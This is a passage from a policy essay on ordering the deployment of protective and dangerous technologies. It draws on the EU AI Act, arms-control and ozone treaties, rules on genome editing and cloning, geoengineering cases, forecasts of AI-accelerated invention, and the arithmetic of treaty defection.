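Fast imitation makes winning less valuable, as Abiri argues, but it also shortens leads, so each month of delay is more likely to lose a country its lead. If a safety test takes three months, a country that is twelve months ahead can run it and still be first, but a country that is two months ahead cannot. Abiri's argument is strongest if being first for a few months brings little benefit, and he recognises that it depends on this.

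The cost of complying with rules seems modest for large developers. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, a study of how companies might get around the EU's AI Act, cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Abiri, by comparison, puts the cost of training a leading American model at roughly $100 million. A €400,000 bill would be a much heavier burden for a small firm. These figures also leave out the value of lost time, which matters most to people who fear a race.

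Abiri also argues that good rules can help an industry by reducing uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. That overstates what one kind of policy can do. His point that environmental rules have a small average effect on competitiveness is better supported, though rules may affect a handful of AI companies differently from the average factory.

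His argument about security matters most for deployment ordering. Many of the rules at risk would require protective technologies: labels that record a video's origin, checks on orders for synthetic DNA that could be used to make pathogens, and tests of what a model can do before release. Abandoning these rules would speed up B, the dangerous technology, and delay A, the protective one. If rivals copy a model within months, the leading country has little time to put those protections in place, and it loses its best opportunity if it uses that time to remove them.

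The fear of falling behind a rival may still be justified. A state might gain a decisive advantage from having a much better code-breaking or hacking system for a few months, and would then have a reason to deploy first even if its rival caught up later. But anyone who wants to abandon a rule on these grounds should be able to say how long the rule delays deployment and what the country would do with the extra time, not just that China is close.

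### Training a model in one country and selling it in another

Companies' threats to leave make the argument about rivals more persuasive. Anthropic told the American government in 2025 that authoritarian regimes were already courting American AI companies, and that energy shortages might force developers abroad. It was complaining about electricity more than safety rules. In 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the company might leave the EU if EU regulations were too strict.

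A company that threatens to leave the EU would have to give up its European customers, but one that threatens only to move a data centre could keep them and train its models elsewhere. A country that regulates only training can lose that work and still have the finished model offered to its residents over the internet.

The EU's AI Act deals with this by regulating sale and use. According to Yew and colleagues, the Act covers an AI system if a company puts it on the EU market or if people in the EU use its output, even when the company is based elsewhere. Like other product rules, the Act still applies after a company moves its laboratory. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue.

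A company might still escape parts of the Act without moving. Yew and colleagues suggest that it could add a person who nominally approves each decision, then argue that the system is not autonomous enough to count as AI. That person's approval may protect nobody, because people tend to accept what a machine recommends. The company could also describe commercial work as scientific research, which the Act exempts. These are mostly predictions, because there was little record of how companies had responded to the Act when Yew and colleagues wrote.

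When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create mutations instead. The resulting plants had similar qualities but were not legally genetically modified, so the producers could keep their European customers without relocating.

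## Agreements and laws that reach across borders

Market rules like the EU's can restrain companies, but it usually takes a treaty to restrain a government that wants B, the dangerous technology. Treaties vary widely in how they check compliance and in what a country loses by staying out.

### Four treaties on dangerous technologies

| Treaty | What members must do | How anyone checks | What non-members lose |
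|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Phase out chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports and measurements of the air | Trade with members in those chemicals |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Destroy chemical weapons and make no more | International inspections | Trade with members in some chemicals |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Never develop or keep biological weapons | No inspections | Almost nothing |
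| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Forgo nuclear weapons, except for five states that already had them | Inspections of civilian nuclear material | Much of the trade in civilian nuclear technology |

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these agreements. Its members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, and to stop trading in them with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, those outside lost more of their suppliers and customers, which gave them a stronger reason to join. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund that paid much of the cost of switching. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, though inexpensive substitutes for CFCs made this much easier.

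Governments report their own figures, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted, and the few years of violations did not seriously damage the ozone layer.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspections. An international organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to chemical plants, and it oversaw the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons, the last of them in the United States in 2023. But inspectors mostly see what a government declares. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over a stockpile, yet international investigators concluded that its forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Any member can demand a short-notice search of a suspicious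 site in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention relied on its members to comply without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme only in 1992. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme sooner, but their findings would have been easier to dispute than the discovery of a warehouse full of nerve gas, because vaccine plants use much the same equipment as biological weapons plants.

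The Non-Proliferation Treaty delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, at least in most countries. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s, but half a century after that only nine did. American promises to defend allies, and the difficulty of the engineering, probably explain much of this. The treaty's inspections, which some proposals for AI treaties copy, have also failed at times. Inspectors missed a secret Iraqi programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea used its membership to acquire nuclear technology before it left in 2003. Countries that stay out of the treaty face trade restrictions, but these can be lifted. Suppliers restricted nuclear trade with India after its 1974 test, then exempted it in 2008 because they wanted its business and its friendship.

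None of these treaties delayed a first deployment. Before these treaties, companies had sold CFCs for more than fifty years, and armies had used chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol and the two weapons conventions limited or ended the use of existing technologies, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty delayed the spread of the bomb to more countries. Their record is most relevant to a B whose harm grows with the number of users. For a B that could harm everyone at first use, rules that governments adopted before anyone had used the technology are better precedents.

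### Heritable genome editing

The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention banned heritable genome editing in 1997, 21 years before the first known use. Article 13 allows an intervention on the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if its aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* reports that 35 states had signed the convention by 2017 and 29 had ratified it. Britain has not signed, and the convention does not apply in Belgium or Germany, according to *Genome Editing in Human Gametes and Embryos*. A country loses nothing by staying out, but it may still have its own ban. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* lists Germany among the countries with a statutory ban.

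The meaning of "aim" is open to dispute. In the British debate on mitochondrial replacement, the purpose was to spare a child from disease, but supporters also hoped to free that child's descendants from it. It is also unclear whether replacing mitochondria counts as modifying the genome. Greece had ratified the convention long before its regulator approved the trial of spindle transfer in 2016, so membership did not prevent the approval of a procedure whose effects daughters can pass on.

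National laws are more widespread. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had laws, guidelines or other documents on editing embryos, eggs or sperm. Seventy countries prohibited heritable editing outright and five more prohibited it with possible exceptions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. None explicitly permitted it. The remaining 31 had unclear rules or did not address it. The survey did not cover nearly half of the world's countries.

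Only 23 countries prohibited laboratory research on edited embryos that nobody will implant, while 11 explicitly permitted it and 56 had no policy on it. This suits deployment ordering fairly well, since scientists in many countries can work on safer methods while laws restrict their use.

The number of bans depends on what counts as one. The Hastings Center's *Transcending Borders in the Ethical Oversight of Human Genome Editing*, an essay from early 2020, put it at nine nations. Baylis and colleagues included guidelines and professional codes as well as statutes, which presumably explains part of the difference. China's 2003 guidelines also prohibited embryo editing but did not stop He Jiankui. In *Response to Levrier re*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) replied to a critic that they had classified the texts as written, without trying to predict how courts or legislatures might treat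 them.

#### The dispute over South Africa's guidelines

In May 2024 South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council issued guidelines with a new section on heritable human genome editing, in which it asked for scientific justification, strict oversight and long-term monitoring. The section attracted little attention until October, when Baylis and Hasson (2024), in *South Africa amended its research guidelines*, warned that the country appeared to be the first to explicitly permit the practice. According to Daily Maverick's *Ethics changes notwithstanding, creating genetically modified babies is still illegal in SA* (2024), the council replied that it had not legalised the practice, because the National Health Act already made it a crime.

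Section 57 of that Act forbids manipulating genetic material for "reproductive cloning", with a penalty of up to five years in prison. It defines reproductive cloning as manipulating genetic material "in order to achieve the reproduction of a human being". Taken literally, this definition could include editing an embryo and implanting it.

Thaldar (2025), a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argues in *Clarifying Misconceptions and Recentring the Debate on Heritable Human Genome Editing* that "reproduction" here means copying. Parliament passed the Act in 2003, a few years after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and the section's heading mentions only cloning. Thaldar adds that if the word meant having children, the section would also outlaw in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors skilfully handle genetic material to produce a child. The Act would then contradict itself,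 because another section provides for IVF.

The heading and the history are good evidence for Thaldar's reading. The argument from IVF is weaker, because a court could take "manipulate" to mean "alter", which would cover editing but not ordinary IVF. Thaldar cites dictionaries to reject that narrower meaning.

The council later withdrew the section, as some of its critics reported in an August 2025 letter, *Withdrawal of section 4.3.2 from the NHREC Guidelines, 2024* (2025). The withdrawal removed the appearance of permission but did not change the Act. If Thaldar is right, South Africa now has neither a ban on heritable editing nor specific guidance about it, though researchers would still need approval from an ethics committee and, for work on embryos, from the health minister.

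#### What the World Health Organization can do

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a committee of 18 experts after He Jiankui's announcement. The committee's 2021 reports, *Human genome editing*, acknowledge that the WHO can encourage a common approach but cannot impose one. The committee wanted the WHO to declare that genome-editing research should take place only in countries that have rules and oversight for it. A lack of rules would then be treated as a prohibition instead of permission, and scientists would lose the easiest way to avoid restrictions elsewhere, which is to work in a country that has none.

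The committee condemned researchers who choose a country to avoid oversight, but it accepted some reasons for patients to travel, such as avoiding a long waiting list or obtaining a proven treatment that their own country forbids on religious grounds. It also recommended a confidential way to report suspicious work. In 2018, such a channel might have mattered more than any treaty, because many outsiders knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing.

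The committee considered models for a permanent international body, including the one that assesses climate science, but found that each would cost far more than governments were spending on the subject. It cites as a success the WHO director-general's request in July 2019 that regulators not approve heritable editing, after which Russia's health ministry refused that autumn to approve Denis Rebrikov's plans. But the ministry relied on a Russian order from 2012, so it might have refused without the WHO's request.

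#### The call for a ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says they see no compelling medical need for such editing and no way to make it safe within that time. The statement has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes. But it proposes stronger laws and practical measures, such as denying funding and academic rewards to scientists who do unsanctioned work and restricting their access to equipment and materials.

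These organisations also have a commercial interest in the outcome, though that does not make the safety argument wrong. Many of their members develop treatments that change only the patient's own cells, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business, much as Jesse Gelsinger's death in 1999 damaged gene therapy.

A fixed ten-year period is an awkward way to order deployment, because safer methods and public agreement may take more or less time. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call that November, in response to companies promoting the technology. In August 2026, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argued against heritable editing for at least the next ten years, which moves the end date from 2035 to 2036. China's 2024 guideline avoids this problem by naming conditions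 instead of a date.

The case for waiting is unusually strong for heritable gene editing because doctors cannot test it gradually. *Heritable human gene editing in global context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers can start a new drug at a tiny dose and stop if a volunteer falls ill. Implanting an edited embryo, however, is a full treatment from the first attempt, and nobody can withdraw it. The study drew on 18 interviews and a workshop in Britain. Many participants expected patients to travel to permissive countries for editing, as infertile couples had travelled to India for surrogacy.

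There is no verified case of such travel so far, and the law may not be the main reason. Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* summarises a talk in which Hank Greely gave three other reasons: the technology has no good use, it faces political resistance and there is little money to be made from it. Greely thought medical tourism was possible if governments did nothing, but probably not for another 10 to 20 years. The companies now raising money for embryo editing evidently expect it to be more profitable than he did.

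### Why nobody has verifiably cloned a person

Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996. Two years later the Council of Europe added a protocol to the Oviedo Convention that prohibited cloning people, but it binds only the states that ratify it. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty at the United Nations. Almost every government opposed the birth of cloned babies, but the talks failed because some, including the United States, would accept only a ban that also covered cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

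Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002. It never let independent scientists test her DNA, and no one has verified the birth of a cloned human since.

Legal bans cannot fully explain why no one is known to have cloned a person. The United States has never passed a federal statute against it, although several states have bans and the FDA claims authority over any attempt. Technical failure was a good explanation at first, because Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 reconstructed eggs. It became less convincing after scientists in Oregon derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013 and a team in Shanghai announced two cloned macaques in 2018.

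Producing those two monkeys took 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers. Anyone who tried the same with people would have to recruit many women, expose them to repeated miscarriages and keep all of them quiet. The scientist could also expect disgrace. Few parents would want the result, because IVF and donated eggs or sperm already help most infertile couples. Sandberg's explanation that demand is very low therefore seems largely right, though the difficulty of secrecy adds to it.

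This is only weak evidence that governments could hold back a B that many people want. It also suggests that negotiators should keep points of agreement separate from disputed questions. Governments agreed about cloned babies but failed to write that agreement into a treaty because they tied it to a question on which they disagreed.

### Climate intervention

Climate intervention, or geoengineering, means deliberately altering the oceans or the atmosphere to counteract global warming. A large enough project would affect everyone, including people whose governments opposed it. Small projects have already gone ahead without most of the world's agreement.

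#### Iron in the Pacific

Ocean fertilisation adds iron or other nutrients to seawater to grow plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide and may then sink. It can disrupt food webs and cause harmful algal blooms. The London Convention and the newer London Protocol, the main global treaties against dumping waste at sea, are the only treaties that explicitly deal with such methods, according to *Marine geoengineering* by the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. In 2008 their members resolved that nobody should fertilise the ocean except for legitimate scientific research.

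In 2012 a company backed by the village of Old Massett spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off Canada's coast. The villagers hoped to revive their salmon fishery and sell carbon credits. The wider public learned of it months later, and Canadian investigators searched the company's offices in 2013. Plankton bloomed, but nobody showed that a large amount of carbon had stayed in the deep ocean.

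The Protocol's members responded in October 2013 by adopting an amendment that would make their restrictions legally binding and let them add other methods later. It would require a national permit for any listed activity, and ocean fertilisation is the only one listed so far. The amendment is not yet in force. Two-thirds of the members must accept it, which is 37 of the 55 that Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) counted. Only six had accepted it by January 2025, and the IMO listed nine later that year.

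Another 28 acceptances would take more than nine years at the 2025 rate of three a year, and more than fifty at the earlier pace. The amending resolution, London Protocol (2013), provides that the non-binding resolutions continue to apply in the meantime. IMO reports that the members disagree about whether companies should do this work at all, but agreed in 2025 on a plan to win more ratifications.

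#### Balloons and a company with $75 million

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, usually with fine particles in the stratosphere. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched two balloons from Baja California in Mexico, carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without the Mexican government's permission. In January 2023 the government announced that it would prohibit such experiments. The company launched its next balloons from Nevada, which was regulatory arbitrage. The amounts released were far too small to affect the climate.

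Stardust Solutions, a company led by Israeli physicists, is better equipped. It announced a $60 million funding round in October 2025. In *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*, Hiar (2026) puts its total funding since 2023 at $75 million. Its particles are made of silica and calcium carbonate. E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* describes a plan to draw stratospheric air into an aircraft flying at about 18 kilometres and test the particles on board, without releasing them.

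Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, expects the technology to be ready by the end of the decade, but Meyer (2025) reports that the company will not use it until governments authorise its use. Outside scientists doubt that it will be ready that soon. In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, David Keith of the University of Chicago estimates that Stardust's method of dispersing particles is still a few orders of magnitude short of practical use. Keith also sees no good case for starting with new particles when scientists know much more about sulphates.

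Yedvab's promise is fairly believable because governments would be his customers. But it is unclear how many governments would have to agree, and a company that needs to repay investors might settle for one government's agreement.

#### The free driver and the great powers

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed what could happen if one government could act on the climate alone. Cutting emissions attracts free riders, because each country pays for its own cuts while everyone shares the benefit. Solar geoengineering, however, might be so cheap that a single country could afford all of it. The country that wants the most cooling would then decide for the world, as a "free driver". Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this can happen without anyone misjudging the common good, because the free driver may be judging its own interests correctly.

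Suppose three countries want 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. If each can add cooling and none can remove it, they all get 1.5. Let each country's loss be the square of the difference between what it wants and what it gets:

loss at 1.5 degrees = 1.3² + 1.0² + 0² = 2.69

If cooling were set at 0.73 degrees, the average of what the three countries want, the total loss would be only 0.93. Weitzman proposed a vote in which cooling increases only as long as a supermajority wants more. With a two-thirds rule, these countries would stop at 0.5 degrees and lose 1.09 in total. As with Bostrom's vote among countries, somebody would still have to make the free driver accept the result.

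Critics think that powerful states would stop a country that tried to cool the climate alone. The legal scholar Edward Parson argued in 2014 that money is a poor measure of who could do it. A country would also need to control suitable territory, keep aircraft flying for years in plain view and deter other states from stopping it by force. Joshua Horton argued in 2011 that opponents could also cancel the cooling by releasing gases that trap heat. India would be unlikely to start a programme that threatened to change China's weather without Chinese consent, given the risk of war. Some critics also suspect that the usual cost estimates are about ten times too low.

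This convincingly answers the fear that a small state or a billionaire could set the world's temperature. It is less reassuring about a great power, which others would hesitate to attack, and many experts still take seriously the danger of one acting alone. Deterrence also needs time to work. Particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a programme must continue for years to have much effect, and its opponents can respond while it is still small. They would not have that time if the technology were a computer that could be used to read everyone's secrets on its first day.

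### Following people and products abroad

A government that cannot get a treaty can still act against its own citizens, because they usually come home. Rosemann and colleagues note that the legal scholar Glenn Cohen calls travel for a medical service prohibited in the traveller's own country "circumvention tourism". Extraterritorial criminal law makes the service a crime wherever the citizen obtains it. Britain, for example, punishes people who help to arrange female genital mutilation abroad. In 2023 a London court convicted a woman who had taken a three-year-old British girl to Kenya in 2006 to be cut.

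That law worked, but 17 years late, and only after the girl had confided in a teacher. Parents who wanted an edited child would have no reason to report themselves. The evidence would be in a foreign clinic, and police there need not help if the procedure is legal in their country. Italy faces these problems with its 2024 law against using surrogates abroad. By the time prosecutors learn of a case, a child has usually been born and may suffer if the parents go to prison.

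Professional sanctions don't require police or a treaty. After his conviction, He Jiankui received a lifetime ban from research in reproductive medicine, and he is not known to have taken part in another pregnancy. But The Hastings Center notes that the ban has no official status outside China, and Daily Maverick cites a report that he has returned to research on editing human embryos. The Hastings Center essay proposes that leading journals refuse papers from offenders and from colleagues who knowingly helped them. This would do more to deter scientists who want recognition than clinics that want customers. It could also suppress evidence about safety, as the rejection of He Jiankui's paper may have done.

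Conditions on market access affect companies more. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits, for example, were enforceable because customs officers could stop a shipment of CFCs or a refrigerator that contained them. The treaty also required its members to consider restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. A clean circuit board looks the same whichever solvent the factory used, and in 1993 the members decided that such restrictions were not feasible.

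In reproductive medicine, officials can control the shipment of embryos across borders. Section 57 of South Africa's health law, whose wording on cloning is disputed, also forbids anyone to import or export a human embryo without the minister's written approval. A similar American rule, if enforced, could have stopped John Zhang's team from shipping embryos to Guadalajara, but the patient could still have flown to Mexico for the whole procedure.

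## What strong AI would change, and how much coordination it would require

Most treaties on dangerous technologies cover a single technology and took years to negotiate. Strong AI, meaning AI able to do most research work, could produce new technologies much faster than governments have ever negotiated agreements on them. This has never happened, so every claim about it is a forecast, and informed people disagree about how fast new technologies would arrive.

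### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, predict that advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort grows much faster. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the hardware available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let developers run about 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year as the year before.

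This growth makes little difference while AI does a small share of research, but a great deal once AI contributes as much as people do. Suppose each contributes 100 units of research effort. If the trends continue, a year later people contribute 104 and AI contributes 2,500, so the total has grown about 13-fold, from 200 to 2,604. At 4% a year, human effort alone would take about 65 years to grow that much.

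Thirteen times the effort would not produce thirteen times the inventions, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and many experiments take a fixed time. The trends may also slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop them. They expect progress in training to slow from at least tenfold a year to about fivefold over the decade. They also expect mathematics and computational biology to speed up more than drug development, which depends on slow and expensive experiments.

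To show what such a pace would feel like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours.

People and institutions would not speed up to match strong AI. In 2020 the FDA held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because it has to announce such meetings 15 days ahead. A delay like that holds back a protective technology even when everybody wants it quickly.

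This unevenness matters more for the order of deployment than the speed itself. In a hypothetical example, scientists have just invented technology A and, at today's pace, would invent the dangerous technology B in ten years. Installing A everywhere it is needed would take six years.

| Forecast | Years until B is invented | Years until A is installed | How long everyone must hold back B |
|---|---|---|---|
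| Today's pace | 10 | 6 | Not at all |
| Invention ten times faster, installation unchanged | 1 | 6 | 5 years |
| Invention ten times faster, installation three times faster | 1 | 2 | 1 year |
| Invention twice as fast, installation unchanged | 5 | 6 | 1 year |

At today's pace, the two technologies would arrive in the right order without any coordination, with four years to spare. If invention alone speeds up, every country able to use B would have to wait five years before using it to preserve that order.

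### The case that deployment stays slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. People and organisations have to change how they work before a new technology has much effect, and they do this slowly. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around it.

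Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. An American company sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the tool missed about two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious and regulators strict. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that invention can get far ahead of use, because developers learn much of what they need from real-world trials, which they cannot rush without putting people at risk.

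Their essay dates from April 2025, and some of its evidence on how people use AI is older, so it cannot show how quickly today's systems will spread. The historical argument doesn't depend on that evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of that argument, since they also think institutions will fall behind.

But slow adoption helps only with some technologies. A has to be in wide use, so slow adoption delays it. If B does harm only when millions of people use it, slow adoption delays the harm too and gives governments time to react. But if a single use of B can harm everyone, it doesn't help that hospitals and factories adopt technology slowly. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy as a whole, and a planned order of deployment could still fail.

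Their essay also explicitly leaves out military AI. An intelligence service that wants a code-breaking computer does not have to win over cautious customers, and it may accept an unreliable prototype.

### What would change for a planned order

#### Expertise and the number of capable countries

Strong AI might replace much of the expertise needed to build B. A country with few physicists could then run thousands of AI systems that do the same work. Materials, equipment and practical skill would still matter, so the effect would be largest for a B made of software and smallest for one that needs a rare metal or a huge factory.

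This would bring invention dates in different countries closer together. In the earlier example, countries X, Y and Z invented B in 2030, 2032 and 2034 and delayed its use by ten, six and one years, so first deployment came in 2035. Suppose strong AI cuts the gaps between their inventions to a tenth, so that Y invents B about two months after X, and Z about five months after X. Z still waits a year and is still the first to deploy B, but now does so in 2031. There is then almost four years less for A to come first, even though no country relaxed its rules and X invented B no sooner.

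The number of countries that could do this depends on who can run strong AI. One current measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated this lag at a few months. If it is four months, persuading the leading companies to withhold a dangerous capability gains about four months before people elsewhere can get a model of similar general ability.

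The lag between open and leading models is a rough guide. It comes from test scores, which may overstate the abilities of open models, and developers of open models may learn from the outputs of leading ones. Companies may also have unreleased models that are better than any they have released. Someone who downloads a model may lack the hardware to run thousands of copies.

The United States is restricting access to advanced chips to limit how many countries can develop strong AI. On 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department tightened China's access, including to chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, defending his government's policy, said China is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

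#### The gain from going first

Faster invention could reverse Abiri's argument, made about the American lead over China, that a short lag makes being first less valuable. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a country four months behind would be missing more than three years of progress at today's pace. Rivals might copy each invention quickly and still never catch up.

That may or may not give the leader a decisive advantage. A country can't turn a new design into thousands of aircraft in four months unless its industry is also much faster, and factories may speed up less than research. A lead in hacking or code-breaking could matter sooner, because software doesn't have to be made in a factory.

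#### The time to negotiate

Slow diplomacy would be a bigger problem if invention were faster. The London Protocol's amendment on ocean fertilisation, adopted in 2013, is still not in force. If technology advanced about ten times faster than it does today, as MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast, an agreement that took this long would arrive after more than a century's worth of new technology. Even in the two months between meetings, technology would advance as much as it now does in about 20 months.

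AI could help governments reach agreements by drafting texts, modelling what each side would accept and advising ministers. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building such tools early, but they still expect the speed of human thinking and official schedules to limit how fast governments decide. Some agreements, such as those on sharing power, may be possible only before strong AI arrives, while nobody knows who will lead.

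#### Detecting violations

Inspectors might use strong AI to search satellite images, shipping records and electricity data for signs of a hidden project. This would help most with a technology that leaves physical traces. But violators could also use AI to hide those traces, and nobody knows which side would benefit more.

Violations may also require fewer chips over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. Those 120 chips could fit in a single room, which would be harder for inspectors to find than a building full of chips.

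### How many defections an agreement can survive

Suppose a group of countries agrees to hold back a B that harms everyone at first use, and call it defection if one of them uses B anyway. If each of n parties has a chance q of defecting in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is (1 − q)^n. For a 90% chance that nobody defects, q can be at most

1 − 0.9^(1/n)

This is the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse, but it applies whether a country defects by mistake or out of self-interest.

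| Parties | Highest yearly chance each, if the agreement must last one year | Highest yearly chance each, if it must last ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 190 | 0.06% | 0.006% |

An agreement with a 90% chance of holding each year has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Installing A faster therefore helps even if it changes nobody's mind about B, because the parties have fewer years in which to defect.

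A rate of 0.06% is demanding but not absurd. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has accumulated roughly 8,000 country-years of membership since it came into force in 1970. North Korea is the only member to have left and tested a bomb, which makes the rate about 0.01% a year. Counting secret programmes such as Iraq's would raise it. But most members lacked the means to build a bomb and had little wish to, and strong AI might supply the means to make other weapons.

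#### When the parties differ

Real parties differ in how likely they are to defect. The chance that at least one does is roughly the sum of their individual chances, which has to stay near 10%. Five capable countries with a 2% chance each already account for almost all of that. Adding 185 others with a 0.001% chance each barely changes the total, so in practice an agreement among 190 countries may depend on those five.

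If each capable country had a 2% chance of defecting in a given year and strong AI raised the number of such countries from five to twenty, the chance of at least one defection that year would rise from about 10% to 33%. To restore the 90% target, inspectors would then have to stop about three-quarters of attempts in time. If a thousand private groups could also build B, meeting the target would require each to have at most about a 1 in 9,500 chance of using it in a given year. Governments would have to hold groups in their own territory to that limit before a treaty between them could work.

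#### When the decisions are connected

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because the same war or scientific discovery can tempt many countries to defect at once. At the extreme, if all parties always acted together and each had a 10% chance of defecting, the chance of any defection would be 10% whether there were two parties or 190.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose that each of twenty countries has a 0.2% chance of defecting in nine years out of ten, but a crisis raises this to 5% in the tenth. The average is 0.68%, above the 0.5% limit in the table, yet the chance of at least one defection in a randomly chosen year is still about 10% because the risk is concentrated in the crisis years. In a crisis year, the chance is 64%. An agreement could therefore look secure for a decade and then fail in a crisis, when it matters most.

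Fear connects countries' decisions in a more harmful way, because a country that expects another to defect has more reason to defect first. Doubts about one country can therefore make all of them more likely to defect. Inspections can reduce that fear, unless they reveal that a rival is close to building B.

### Matching coordination to the hazard

Few technologies need coordination as strict as the bottom row of that table. The amount needed depends on whom B can harm and how much industry it takes to use B.

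| Who is at risk, and what B requires | Example | Coordination needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the people who use it | Stem-cell injections | National rules and shared records |
| People elsewhere, but only through a large industry | Ozone-destroying chemicals | A club of countries that controls the major markets or supplies |
| Everyone, after one use by a small group | Bostrom's self-replicating nanobots | Restraint by nearly every country, with inspections |

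A well-enforced national law on stem-cell injections would achieve most of what a worldwide treaty could. Some patients would still travel abroad for injections, and some would be hurt, but this would not make the patients who stayed at home any less safe. National rules can also protect most children, because few families travel abroad to avoid them.

A club of countries works when a company cannot make or sell B without its members. The Montreal Protocol worked this way, and most of the countries that eventually joined did not have to do so at the start. A club can also restrain a B with global effects if building it takes equipment that only a few countries make. The code-breaking computer may be an example for now. Using it once could harm people everywhere, but few countries could build one, so controlling the specialised parts might be enough.

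Strong AI could move technologies from the second group to the third by finding ways to make B with ordinary equipment. A club that was large enough when members signed might be useless a few years later. As invention speeds up, governments would therefore need to review more often which group a technology belongs to.

A government that treats every invention like the nanobots will use up its influence on restrictions that other countries see no reason to accept. The opposite mistake, treating a global hazard as a private risk, may be impossible to correct.

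Improving A can reduce the coordination needed. Once banks and ministries have installed encryption that resists quantum computers, it matters much less who owns one. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this kind of resilience to limiting who can have AI, partly because they doubt such limits can be enforced. Resilience helps much less where nobody knows how to build an adequate A.

### Certifying jurisdictions

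*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a club of states for AI. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions that enforce them, rather than certifying individual companies. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them.

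The proposal borrows from existing bodies that do similar work. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee air safety. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks become wary of doing business there. A country can therefore lose money by having weak controls, even if nobody forces it to sign an agreement.

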